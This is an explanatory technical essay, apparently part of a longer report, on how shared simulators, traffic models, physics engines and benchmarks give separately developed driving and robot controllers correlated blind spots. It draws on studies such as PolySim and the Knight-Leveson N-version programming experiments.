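# How shared simulators and shared models of other systems give separately built controllers the same blind spots

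## What a simulator contains and what developers share

Developers of self-driving cars, walking robots and other automated machines train and test much of their software in simulators, programs that compute what would happen if the machine took a given action. Separate developers often use the same simulator, or the same part of one. If the shared software simulates the world inaccurately, products with no code in common can fail in the same situations. Having several of these products on the market, or several in one system as backups for each other, then protects people less than it appears to.

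Suppose two companies each build software for driving a car. They hire different engineers, choose different designs and keep their code secret from each other, but both train their software among the same simulated drivers, who always brake when another car squeezes in ahead of them. Both companies will end up with software that squeezes in, and neither will see a problem in its tests, because the tests use the same simulated drivers. On a real motorway some drivers hold their speed, and both products will misjudge merges in front of them.

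Any developer can use the same simulator and traffic model as others. In 2026 the chip maker NVIDIA announced AlpaGym, an open-source framework for training driving software inside its simulator AlpaSim. According to NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*, the release includes a model of the surrounding traffic and default reward functions, the formulas that score the driving. The traffic model builds on CAT-K, a method for learning traffic behaviour from recorded trajectories that Zhang, Karkus and colleagues (2024) developed in *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models*. It is unclear how many cars on the road use software developed with these tools. NVIDIA (2026) reported more than 600,000 downloads of its Alpamayo driving models by August, but warned against treating downloads as production use.

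### Training and testing a controller

A controller is a program that turns observations into actions. A car's controller takes in camera images, or a list of nearby objects, and outputs steering and braking commands. Engineers write some controllers by hand and train others with machine learning. Researchers call a trained controller a policy.

In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) taught two commercial humanoid robots to walk at a commanded speed. A simulator ran thousands of copies of the robot at once. At each step, the policy read the simulated sensors and chose a movement for the joints, and the simulator computed where that left the robot. A reward formula with fewer than ten terms gave points for matching the commanded speed and took points away for faults such as a leaning torso or jerky commands. The learning algorithm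 shifted the policy towards whatever had earned more points. Training took 15 minutes on a single graphics card, after which the team loaded policies onto the real robots. Seo and colleagues write that developers usually discover on the real robot something that the simulator left out, correct the simulator and train again, repeating this cycle until the policy is reliable.

Testing takes two forms. In an open-loop test the developer replays a recording and compares the controller's choices with what a human did. In a closed-loop test the controller's actions change what happens next, so that a small error can carry the car into a position that no recording contains. The two can rank controllers in opposite orders. nuPlan, a driving benchmark that Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, describe, includes both. A learned planner named UrbanDriver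 scored 0.90 out of 1 in open loop and a simple rule-based planner only 0.30. In closed loop, with the surrounding traffic replayed from recordings, UrbanDriver fell to 0.68 and the rule-based planner rose to 0.73. (The open-loop score measures closeness to the human's path and the closed-loop score measures safety, progress and comfort, so the change of order means more than the size of either change.)

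Real-world trials cannot replace simulation. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a review of 235 studies, gives three reasons for cars. Showing with statistical confidence that an automated car's fatality rate matches that of human drivers would take hundreds of millions of kilometres, a software change can require gathering the evidence again, and the trials expose other road users to the failures engineers are looking for. For robots, *Isaac Lab* (NVIDIA, 2025) adds that high-speed collisions and hardware faults are hard to reproduce, and that real-world data skew towards normal conditions. Developers will therefore keep using simulators, and the practical choice is which ones to use and how many.

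### The parts of a simulator

Four parts of a simulator matter for shared failures: the physics engine, the counterpart models, the scenario set and the scoring rule. Developers can take each part from a different source. AlpaSim, for example, runs its traffic, physics and camera images as separate processes, and *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) replaced the process that draws the camera images with a generative video model. Two companies can therefore share only the traffic simulation, or use different traffic simulations and share all the other parts.

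The physics engine computes motion, contact and friction. It has to be fast as well as accurate, so designers simplify the physics. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) note in *The Reality Gap in Robotics* that most robot simulators treat bodies and joints as rigid and model contact between surfaces as single points or as springs and dampers.

Much robotics research relies on a few physics engines. One is MuJoCo, which many robot-learning frameworks and benchmarks have adopted, according to *Building a Scalable, Reproducible, Evaluatable, and Closed-Loop Simulation Environment Foundation* (2026). Another is PhysX, the engine inside NVIDIA's Isaac family of robot simulators. *Booster Lab* (2026) lists three training frameworks for humanoid robots, Humanoid-Gym, Booster Gym and TienKung-Lab, and all three run on Isaac software. Developers who choose different simulators may still get the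 same physics engine. Gao, Pagnucco and colleagues (2026) compare nine popular platforms in *NVIDIA Isaac Sim* and list PhysX for three of them: Isaac Sim, the driving simulator CARLA and the game engine Unity.

Developers already know about some of the errors they share. *Booster Gym* (2025) uses Isaac Gym partly because the robotics community had widely adopted it. Its developers knew that Isaac Gym's physics engine, PhysX, estimates contact forces less accurately and does not support closed kinematic chains (linkages that form a loop), and they designed around both limits. *Impact of Static Friction on Sim2Real in Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise rates PhysX below MuJoCo for physical fidelity, and reports that researchers often test policies trained in Isaac by running them in MuJoCo. This check will catch an error that only one of the engines has, but will miss anything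 that both leave out.

A counterpart model is the simulator's model of another acting system, such as a driver, an aircraft, an opponent or a user. In nuPlan, the reacting cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula for how a car follows the one ahead, while pedestrians and cyclists only repeat their recorded movements, whatever the car under test does. Karnchanachari and colleagues left them unreactive because their behaviour is often uncooperative and hard to model. Aljalbout and colleagues report that robot simulators usually represent people as simplified agents with preset movements and basic reactions. Engineers who study power grids rely on library models of power plants. Counterpart models are harder to get right than models of floors and tyres. An engineer can measure a floor's friction, but drivers respond differently to a car cutting in, and their responses may change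 once automated cars become common.

The scenario set determines which situations a controller encounters. CARLA, an open-source simulator with ready-made towns, is the most common source of scenarios in driving research. Lambertenghi and colleagues found it in 45 of the 235 studies they reviewed, against 16 each for the next two platforms. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers around 100 peer-reviewed papers that train, test or validate learned driving policies in CARLA. nuPlan's developers drew its scenarios from 1,282 hours of real driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore and sorted them into 73 types. They excluded heavy rain and night driving because both would have degraded the automatic labelling of the recordings, so every team that develops a planner on nuPlan alone works without scenarios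 in those conditions.

The scoring rule says what counts as good. nuPlan's closed-loop score for one scenario has the form

score = (product of the pass-or-fail terms) × (weighted average of the graded terms)

The pass-or-fail terms cover at-fault collisions, leaving the drivable area, failing to make progress and driving against traffic. A zero on any of them makes the whole score zero, although an at-fault collision or driving against traffic can also earn a half. The graded terms are time to collision (weight 5), progress along the route (5), compliance with the speed limit (4) and passenger comfort (2). The formula doesn't measure how hard other drivers have to brake, so teams that optimize for this score have no reason to limit that braking. All entrants in the first public nuPlan challenge competed on this score. AlpaGym extends the sharing to training, since NVIDIA has developers build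 their reward functions from AlpaSim's metrics.

All these counts come from published research. Simulator sharing is well documented among researchers, but its extent among companies with products on the road is mostly a guess. The published record is also incomplete. Karnchanachari and colleagues point out that many works use proprietary simulators and do not give enough information for others to reproduce the results. *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (2025), a review of research on rare driving situations, found that 19% of its studies used CARLA and 11% did not name a simulator.

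### Mismodelling and blind spots

Researchers call the difference between a simulator and the world the reality gap. Lambertenghi and colleagues describe two ways it affects testing. When simulated conditions are harder than real ones, tests raise false alarms, and engineers waste effort on defects that exist only in the simulator. When simulated conditions are easier, tests miss failures that would occur on the road and give engineers false confidence.

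Aljalbout and colleagues separate the reality gap from the performance gap, which concerns one particular policy. Write J(π) for the total reward that a policy π earns on average, with later rewards counting for a little less. The performance gap is then

|J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|

or the distance between the policy's average in the simulator and its average in the world. A simulator can be wrong in many respects and still leave this number small, so long as the policy tolerates the errors. For safety the trouble lies in the averaging. Give a policy one point for each trip without a crash. If it never crashes in simulation and crashes on one real trip in 10,000, its performance gap is 0.0001, which few developers would notice in their statistics.

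Mismodelling means something narrower, a difference between the simulator and the world that changes which action is best. Leaving out ambulances qualifies, while giving a cloud the wrong shape seldom does. *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2020) introduces its work with the example of a driving simulator that has no emergency vehicles. Software trained there has no features for telling an ambulance from a large white car, so on a real road it treats the two alike and drives on when it should pull over. More training in the same simulator would not help, because the two situations look identical to the software but call for different actions.

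Ramakrishnan and colleagues used "blind spots" for regions of the world where a simulator-trained agent makes unexpected errors because its training environment does not match reality. Several of them had already posed the problem in 2018. They studied how to predict a single agent's blind spots from human feedback. The ambulance was an illustration, and their experiments used two simple games. To compare several developers, the definition must also refer to testing, so a blind spot here is a set of situations in which a controller fails and its developer's own tests do not reveal the failure. Suppose two companies train their controllers without ambulances, and one of them later tests on a track with a real ambulance. Both controllers have the same defect, but only the company that skipped the track test has a blind spot.

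The most common defence is domain randomization, which varies the simulator's parameters during training so that the controller tolerates a range of conditions. Seo and colleagues varied friction, the robot's mass and the delay before commands took effect, and they pushed the simulated robot every few seconds. This helps with quantities that the simulator already contains, but it does not add things the simulator lacks, such as an ambulance on a simulated road. Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *PolySim*, argue that randomization does not change the underlying rules of motion, so the randomized versions all stay close to the original simulator. They add that most controllers for humanoid robots are trained in a single simulator.

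When two or more controllers fail in the same situation, the failure is coincident. Some coincident failures happen by chance. If two controllers each fail in one situation out of 100, independently of each other, both will fail in about one out of 10,000. Failures are correlated when they coincide more often than they would if they were independent. Monoculture, a cause of correlated failure, is the reliance of many separate actors on the same tool, model or component. Its merits are disputed.

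### Copies, components and simulators

Controllers can fail together for reasons unrelated to simulators. If one company runs the same software in 10,000 cars, a merge that one car can't handle will be too hard for the others as well. Separate products may also contain the same part from a supplier. Alpamayo could become an example. NVIDIA offers its models as teachers, large models from which a carmaker trains a smaller one for use in the vehicle, and it expects the first production cars with such software around late 2026 or early 2027. A flaw in the teacher could then appear in the cars of several brands. In both situations, though, the vehicle contains the shared software or something derived from it, so an investigator can look for it there.

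Shared blind spots are hardest to see when separate products have only a simulator or a test in common. The simulator stays in the developer's data centre, so it does not appear on a list of the car's parts. Two companies can truthfully tell a regulator that they wrote all their driving software themselves, but training in the same simulator may still have made both products rely on other drivers to cooperate.

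Companies that share a simulator can also share a driving model. Of NVIDIA's own driving models, AlpaGym supported only Alpamayo 1.5 as of August 2026. Companies that start from that model share both the model and the simulated traffic, while a company that plugs in its own model, as AlpaGym allows, shares only the traffic. If cars from two companies that started from Alpamayo 1.5 failed at the same merge, an investigator could not tell from that alone whether the shared model or the simulated traffic was to blame.

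## How an error in a simulator becomes a blind spot in a controller

An error in a simulator can become a blind spot by three routes. In exploitation, the simulator rewards an action that has bad results in the real world, and training steers every controller towards that action. In omission, a situation never occurs in training, so training does not determine what the controller does when it meets that situation on the road. In false assurance, a shared test contains the error, and controllers pass it despite their faults, however those faults arose. The route affects how similar the controllers of separate teams turn out to be.

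### Exploitation

Take a car that drives at 15 m/s and wants to merge ahead of a car coming up in the next lane at 25 m/s. The gap between them closes at 10 m/s. If the merging car holds its speed, the rear car has to lose 10 m/s before it reaches the other's bumper. For a closing speed v, a reaction time τ and a braking rate a, the rear car needs

gap = v × τ + v² / (2a)

The first term is the distance it loses before it starts to brake, and the second is the distance it loses while braking.

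Suppose the rear car in the simulator brakes at once, at 6 m/s². It needs 100/12 = 8.3 m. A driver who brakes just as hard but takes one second to react needs 10 m more, or 18.3 m.

A team now trains a controller to make progress without crashing. Early in training, the controller tries gaps of many sizes. In the simulator, merging into a 7 m gap causes a crash and loses points, while merging into a 9 m gap saves time without a crash, so the learning algorithm makes merges like the second more frequent. After enough trials, the controller accepts any gap above about 8.3 m. On the road, every gap between 8.3 and 18.3 m is unsafe. At 9 m, the driver behind hits the merging car at the full 10 m/s, before touching the brake. At 15 m, the driver starts braking with 5 m left and still hits the car at 6.3 m/s.

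The 8.3 m comes from the simulated driver and owes nothing to the team's methods. A second team with other engineers, another network and another learning algorithm will arrive at the same threshold if it also optimizes progress against that driver. Better training makes this worse, since a half-trained controller might still hesitate at 12 m. Tests against the same simulated driver will show no crashes. (The Intelligent Driver Model, in its standard form, also responds without a delay.)

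The two teams end up with the same blind spot only because the error makes the controller's task easier in simulation. If the simulated driver took two seconds to react, both teams would learn to wait for a gap of 28.3 m, which would slow merging but cause no collisions. A team whose reward required 10 m to spare after every merge would also end up safe, without noticing the error.

In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) measured exploitation in a walking robot. The simulator was a neural network that predicts the next state of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, from its recent states. Singh rebuilt this network, trained it on the 200 seconds of walking data that its developers had released, and trained policies inside three versions of it. In the learned simulators, these policies scored 5.13, 3.95 and 3.79, compared with 2.07 for a policy trained in the developers'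 released model. Singh then tested the policies in a separate MuJoCo model of the robot. Those trained in the rebuilt versions fell in every episode, while the policy from the released model fell in 10% of episodes.

Much of this is due to the recording, which contains no falls. The simulators trained on it predicted a fall in at most 0.2% of imagined episodes. Training had also moved the failed policies into regions where the network's errors happened to favour them, 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than the developers' own policy.

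A more accurate simulator does not necessarily produce a better controller. Singh adjusted 18 copies of the released model to data from the MuJoCo robot. All 18 then predicted that robot's motion better than the original did, both one step and eight steps ahead, but 13 produced policies that failed to walk. Checking a simulator against recordings measures its errors along paths that some robot has already taken, but an optimizer often finds policies that take the robot along other paths.

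Singh also trained two policies in each of nine simulators, all versions of the released model. Both policies walked in three of the simulators, and neither did in the other six. In 14 of the 18 adjusted copies, the first two policies also had the same outcome. The simulator evidently shaped the outcome more than chance did. But every policy came from the same training code, so the agreement is weak evidence about teams that use different methods. Singh also used no real robot.

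Training can find an exploit only if the controller runs into the simulator's error while trying out actions. Separately built controllers are therefore most likely to converge on exploits that are easy to find and earn a high reward, such as the tight merge.

### Omission

If the simulator never produces a situation, no reward depends on what the controller does in it. The controller still outputs something in that situation, but its output follows from details that nobody chose for the purpose, such as the network's starting values or the order of the training data.

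Researchers call this underspecification, following *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). A training process is underspecified if it can return many models that score equally well on test data from the same source as the training data. D'Amour and colleagues found that such models often behaved very differently from each other once conditions changed. The usual explanation for failure after deployment had been structural, that the training data reward something that does not hold in use, which would give two identically trained models the same defects.

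Their simplest example is an epidemic. In the standard model, the number of infected people I in a population of N changes at the rate

dI/dt = β × (I/N) × S − I/D

where S is the number of people still susceptible, β is the transmission rate and D is how long a person stays infectious. Early on, nearly everybody is susceptible, so infections grow at the rate β − 1/D. The early data reveal only this difference. A β of 0.30 a day with a ten-day infection gives growth of 0.20 a day, and so does a β of 0.45 with a four-day infection. Both fit the first weeks perfectly. At the peak, however, the first predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at once, and the second about 12%. Which pair the software returns depends on the value from which it began its search.

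Large networks behave similarly. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in random seed. All 50 scored within a fraction of a percentage point of 75.9% on ordinary test images, but they differed in how well they coped with altered images. For a simpler network, the team showed theoretically that one can construct a small shift in the inputs that triples one model's error and barely affects another model with the same test score. These models are predictors, not controllers, but *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about learned policies. Their behaviour can vary between training runs even when final rewards look similar, and their robustness and failure modes vary with it.

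This helps slightly when two controllers are meant to back each other up, because their arbitrary behaviour may differ. But there are two reasons not to count on that difference.

The first is that training may have given no team's controller a reason to learn the right response. Pulling over is only one of many things a car could do when it detects a siren. One untrained car may drive on and another may stop in the middle of the lane. Their actions differ, but both have failed in the same situation, which is all a coincident failure requires.

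The other reason is that an omitted situation can look like a familiar one, as the ambulance does in the example from Ramakrishnan and colleagues. The software then does whatever it learned to do around large white cars, and so will every other team's software with the same limitation. Ramakrishnan and colleagues add that the software's own uncertainty estimates give no warning here. The software is confident when it makes these mistakes, so a controller designed to slow down when unsure would not slow down.

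A simulator's default settings can also leave something out. For *SKooP*, D'Elia, Zhan and colleagues (2026) trained a four-legged robot to walk on its hind legs in Isaac Gym, which by default sets rotor inertia, the resistance of a motor's spinning part to changes in speed, to zero. Any team that keeps the default trains without rotor inertia and may never know. When D'Elia and colleagues also set it to zero in MuJoCo, the robot failed. With a small positive value in MuJoCo, the policy completed every reported test, although its squared error in turning speed was roughly two to three times as large as in Isaac Gym. Training with the default therefore did this policy limited harm, so a setting can be wrong for everyone without becoming a blind spot.

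### False assurance

Exploitation and omission both create blind spots through training. A shared test can also leave separate products with the same blind spot, even if their developers trained them in entirely different ways.

Cars from three companies might all merge into gaps that are too small, each for a different reason. One company might have trained its software against simulated drivers who brake immediately. Another might have trained its software to imitate recordings of aggressive human drivers. At the third, a programmer might have entered the wrong minimum distance. All three cars would pass a test against simulated drivers who brake immediately, because those drivers would slow down in time to avoid a collision.

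Repeated use of the same test makes products more alike. Each company fixes the faults that the test reveals, so after many rounds the remaining faults lie mostly in situations that the test gets wrong or leaves out, and those situations are the same for every company that uses it. Developers also tune their software to raise its score. If tight merges earn points for progress, engineers at a cautious company will manually reduce the gaps their software accepts, and it will end up with the same error it would have learned in a training simulator.

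Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, traced an error in PhysX, a widely used physics engine, to a fixed threshold in its collision detection. In one task of the RoboTwin 2.0 benchmark, which runs on PhysX, a robot arm places a can in a basket. The threshold gives wrong results on small pieces of thin wall. The engine then calculates that the can and the wall overlap by about two centimetres when they are not touching. It removes this overlap within one four-millisecond step, which throws the can out at several metres per second, and the benchmark records a failure.

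This happened to systems with little in common. On five tasks with thin-walled containers, ejections occurred in 40 of 44 failures by LingBot-VA, a model that predicts future video along with its actions. They also occurred in 6 of 10 failures by HyVLA, which works from images and language, and in 16 of 22 failures on the can task by the benchmark's own scripted expert, which is given the exact position of every object. After Zhou and colleagues corrected the threshold, LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 new runs, up from 89, and HyVLA in 94, up from 90.

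Here the test was harsher than the world, so it raised false alarms and gave nobody false assurance. An error of the opposite kind would be much harder to find, because developers investigate failures and seldom investigate successes. Some of the successes in this benchmark were in fact doubtful. Nineteen of LingBot-VA's contained an ejection too, since a can that flies out sometimes lands back in the basket. When Zhou and colleagues replayed those episodes with the ejection suppressed, 10 of the 19 failed. (The robot may have been reacting to the flying can, so a failed replay does not prove that the original pass was undeserved.)

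The error also changed which of five models ranked first. The released engine put HyVLA first, but the repaired engine ranked the models in a different order, which matched their order on a real robot. Developers who chose the model with the best score on the released benchmark would all have wrongly chosen HyVLA.

### One robot in four physics engines

PolySim, the October 2025 study by Lei and colleagues, measured how much a policy depends on the engine that trained it. The team taught a simulated humanoid robot to copy 14 human motions of varying difficulty. It trained policies in Isaac Gym, Isaac Sim and Genesis, separately and in combination, and held back a fourth engine, MuJoCo, for testing. A trial counted as a failure if the robot's body strayed, on average, more than half a metre from the reference motion at any point. To isolate the effect of the engines, the team did not randomize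 any physical parameters in this test. The success rates, in per cent, were:

| Trained in | Tested in Isaac Gym | Isaac Sim | Genesis | MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Gym | 100 | 32.1 | 22.9 | 50.0 |
| Isaac Sim | 14.3 | 95.7 | 60.0 | 3.6 |
| Genesis | 4.3 | 72.1 | 100 | 12.1 |
| Isaac Sim and Genesis | 40.0 | 100 | 100 | 10.0 |

Every policy trained in a single engine did well in that engine and much worse in the others. A team that trained and tested only in Isaac Sim would have seen 95.7% and not known that the policy scored 3.6% in MuJoCo. The two Isaac simulators also gave different results, although both are NVIDIA products that use PhysX and Lei and colleagues had matched friction, masses, motor settings and time steps as closely as the software allowed. Two teams that use the same engine may therefore have less in common than they appear to if their versions or settings differ.

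Training in several engines at once helped, but unevenly. A controller trained in Isaac Gym and Genesis scored 100% in Isaac Gym and 82.9% in Isaac Sim, while one trained in Isaac Gym and Isaac Sim scored 100% in both. A controller trained in all three engines scored 92.9% in Isaac Gym, 100% in Isaac Sim and 56.4% in MuJoCo.

The gain highlighted in the study's abstract, 52.8 percentage points in MuJoCo, is over Isaac Sim alone. The gain over Genesis alone is 44.3 points, and over Isaac Gym, the best single engine, only 6.4. Adding engines did not always help, since Isaac Sim with Genesis scored slightly lower in MuJoCo than Genesis alone. Most of the benefit seems to come from including Isaac Gym. Still, a team can't know in advance which engine will best match the real world, so training in several reduces the risk of relying on a bad one.

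The engines had to run side by side during training. When Lei and colleagues instead trained policies on five of the motions in one engine after another, success in the unseen engines rose by only 3.5% in Isaac Sim and 4.9% in Genesis, and fell in Isaac Gym and MuJoCo. The policies tended to forget the earlier engine while learning the later one.

Studies from 2026 find much smaller differences between engines. *UniLab* (2026) moved humanoid policies in both directions between MotrixSim and MuJoCoUni, a version of MuJoCo, and ran 100 episodes for each test. Policies for walking, dancing and flipping off a wall succeeded every time in both engines. Only a shuttle run did worse after the move, dropping from 100% to 92% in one direction and from 97% to 91% in the other. In *GLoRI* (2026), a policy trained in Isaac Gym for household tasks such as carrying a box completed 97% of familiar motions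 and 93.9% of new ones in MuJoCo. Success rates were lower in *ComplexMimic* (2026), where three methods for moving through cluttered scenes succeeded 76.9%, 61.2% and 54.8% of the time after transfer from Isaac Gym to Isaac Lab.

These rates are not directly comparable, because the motions and the definitions of success differ. Papers that introduce a new method also have a reason to show that it transfers. Even so, PolySim's drop from 95.7% to 3.6% looks more like a bad case than a typical example of how much a policy depends on its engine.

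### Why randomizing parameters leaves the structure unchanged

Many developers would expect domain randomization to prevent such failures. A simulator computes the next state as

next state = f(state, action; θ)

where θ stands for adjustable numbers such as mass, friction and delay, and f for the rules that use them: how the engine detects contact, how it resolves a collision, how it models a motor. Randomization draws a new θ for each simulated robot and keeps the same f.

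In the merging example, the simulated driver's rule is gap = v² / (2a), and a team can vary only the braking rate a. If the team varies it between 4 and 8 m/s², the gap that the rear car needs ranges from 6.3 to 12.5 m, and a controller that avoids every simulated crash will wait for 12.5 m. That is safer than 8.3 m but still short of 18.3 m. Varying a cannot make the driver slow to react, because the rule does not include reaction time.

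The team could widen the range of braking rates until weak braking makes up for the missing reaction time. At 2.73 m/s² the simulated driver needs 18.3 m, which is correct for this merge but wrong at other closing speeds. At 5 m/s the controller would accept 4.6 m where the real driver needs 7.1 m, and at 20 m/s it would require 73 m where 53 m is enough. Reaction distance grows in proportion to speed and braking distance grows with its square, so no single braking rate can reproduce the effect of a delay at all speeds. The remedy is to add reaction time to the rule, after which randomizing it becomes useful.

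The flying can is an example of this in a real physics engine. Zhou and colleagues placed the can at 300 resting positions in its basket, with no robot present. In PhysX, it flew out in 91% of them. The figure was 90% when they made the can ten times heavier, and also 90% when they raised the number of passes the engine makes to resolve each contact. In MuJoCo, which removes overlaps gradually, the can flew out in 5%. A team that randomized the can's mass would still have trained and tested with the false collisions.

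Whether an error counts as one of parameter or structure depends on what the engine lets its users adjust. PhysX lets users cap the speed at which it separates overlapping bodies, and a cap of 0.1 m/s stopped all the ejections in the test without a robot. But a looser cap of 1 m/s, applied throughout each episode, cut LingBot-VA's success on another basket task from 90% to 50%.

Lei and colleagues compared randomizing parameters with training in extra engines, using one motion called "Kobe". Policies trained with randomized parameters in either Isaac Gym or Isaac Sim succeeded 10% of the time in MuJoCo. Training in both engines without randomization also gave 10%. Adding Genesis as a third training engine raised the success rate to 100%.

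This is thin evidence for a general claim. It covers one motion, and two engines did no better than one engine with randomization. The comparison also has no entry for Genesis alone, so the jump may come from something that Genesis gets right about this motion and not from variety as such. Nor is randomization useless for moving between engines. *MASkillBlender* (2026) gave a policy for two humanoids carrying an object a short period of broader randomization before moving it from Isaac Gym to MuJoCo, where it kept performing well. (A policy for a second task made the same move without the extra training and also held up.)

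### What mixing engines can remove

Lei and colleagues also offer a theorem on why several engines should beat one. It starts from the size of an engine's error. Write T₀ for the real probabilities of the robot's next state, given its present state and action, and Tᵢ for the probabilities in engine i. The theorem measures the difference between them by the Wasserstein distance W, the average distance one would have to move the probability in Tᵢ to turn it into T₀. Let Δᵢ be the largest value of W(T₀, Tᵢ) over all states and actions, and let Gᵢ be the largest difference, over all the policies considered, between the total reward a policy earns in engine i and in the world. Then

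Gᵢ ≤ γ / (1 − γ) × L × Δᵢ

Here γ is the discount factor, a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and L limits how sharply expected future reward can change with a small change in state. The gap between simulation and reality is at most the engine's worst one-step error multiplied by L and by γ / (1 − γ), which grows as the policy looks further ahead. With γ = 0.99, γ / (1 − γ) is 99, so small errors at each step can add up to a large gap.

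A mixture of engines has the probabilities

T_Q = w₁T₁ + w₂T₂ + … + w_N T_N

with weights that are zero or more and sum to 1. Let ε be the largest error that remains in the best possible mixture. The theorem assumes that ε is smaller than every Δᵢ, or in plain terms that reality lies closer to some mixture of the engines than to any one of them. If so, the same formula with ε in place of Δᵢ gives a tighter bound.

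Mixing physics engines dilutes the errors they make in different situations, but not an error they all share. Suppose two engines predict where a robot's foot will end up. Engine A is 10 mm off when the foot lands on its heel and exact when it lands on its toe, and engine B is the reverse. Each engine has a worst error of 10 mm, but an equal mixture is off by only 5 mm on average for either kind of landing. Now suppose that both engines are 10 mm off on heel landings because both treat the sole of the foot as rigid, as most robot simulators do. Every mixture of the two is then also 10 mm off on those landings. Likewise, if every engine gives an event zero probability, so does every mixture.

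There are three other reasons to be cautious about the theorem. A lower ceiling on the gap does not guarantee a smaller gap, so the proof also assumes that some policies nearly reach the ceiling for a single engine. The best weights depend on the real dynamics, which the developer does not know. And the theorem's mixture picks an engine at random for each step, whereas PolySim keeps each simulated robot in one engine throughout.

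Lei and colleagues trained policies in several engines with randomized parameters, then ran them on a real humanoid, the Unitree G1. They report that all of the policies worked without further training. For the real robot, however, they give no success rates and no comparison with single-engine policies, so the study doesn't show how much the extra engines helped outside simulation.

The study also did not test whether policies from different teams fail on the same motions. One team trained all the policies with one learning algorithm and reports success averaged over the motions. These averages don't show whether the policies fail together more often than chance would predict. In MuJoCo, policies trained in Isaac Sim failed 96.4% of the time and policies trained in Genesis failed 87.9% of the time, so the two would fail together in about 85% of trials even if their failures were independent.

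## Why separately built controllers fail together: the probability

Finding out whether separately built software fails together more often than chance predicts takes many programs for the same task, written by people who do not confer, and a very large number of tests. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran such an experiment in the 1980s. They were studying N-version programming, in which several teams each write their own version of a program, a computer runs all the versions at once, and the majority's answer is used. The method was appealing because people assumed that separately written versions would fail independently, so a majority would almost never fail on the same input.

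### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, write 27 programs from a single specification. Each program read simulated radar echoes and decided whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Every program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and each got a different set, because a common set would have filtered out some of the shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and recorded a failure whenever any of a program's 241 outputs differed from a reference program's.

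The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed at once on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, each at its own rate, there would have been about 126 such inputs. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level. Programs from different universities also failed together more often than chance predicts, so students at one university thinking alike does not explain the excess. One Virginia program failed 2,297 times and one Irvine program failed 936 times. They failed together on 325 inputs, compared with about two expected by chance.

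Four of the programmers made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different answer in borderline cases because of rounding. Yet this mistake made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times. Knight and Leveson add in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) that many of the faults behind coincident failures looked unrelated and were sometimes in entirely different parts of the programs. Two programs can therefore fail together without containing the same error if the same inputs are hard for both.

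In the reply, Knight and Leveson answer Algirdas Avizienis, one of the originators of N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. Between them, these critics had called the programming process casual, the task small and the testing inadequate. They also pointed to an experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles, with six programs in six languages, where the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair. Knight and Leveson respond that a count of identical faults does not show how often programs fail together, and that nobody had tested those six programs for independence. They also cite *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, which describes a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs from four universities. That experiment used a development method close to the one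 the critics favoured, and Kelly took part in it. The team also rejected the assumption that the programs fail independently.

The reply is convincing on the narrow question of independence. The objection about scale is stronger, because students wrote all these programs and the longest of the radar programs had about 1,000 lines. Knight and Leveson limited their own conclusion to the program they studied.

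AI has since made the experiment easier to repeat. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to AI coding agents built on 23 different models, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with 115 expected if their failures were independent. Using different programming languages did not prevent shared failures. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs had failures, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was to compute the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them.

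Redundancy still helped in both experiments, though less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. For the student programs, Knight and Leveson report an average failure rate of 0.0007 for one program and 0.00004 for a majority vote of three, compared with about 0.000001 if failures had been independent. For the AI programs, Ron and colleagues found that voting in threes cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but more than half of the 387 came from a single bad program that any two sound ones would outvote. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested code from 12 language models on 224 programming problems. Votes among five programs improved reliability by 44% of what independent failures would have allowed, and by only 24% when all five programs came from the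 same model.

### Uneven difficulty

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explains why programmers who never communicate can still produce programs that fail together. The argument applies unchanged to controllers. Of all the controllers that separate teams might build for a task, some share θ(x) would fail in situation x. This share is also the chance that a controller drawn at random fails in x.

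Now draw two controllers and put both in situation x. Because the teams worked separately, one controller's failure in x does not change the chance that the other fails there, so both fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x). To get the probability for a situation that comes up at random, average over all situations, weighting each by how often it occurs:

P(one fails) = E[θ]

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

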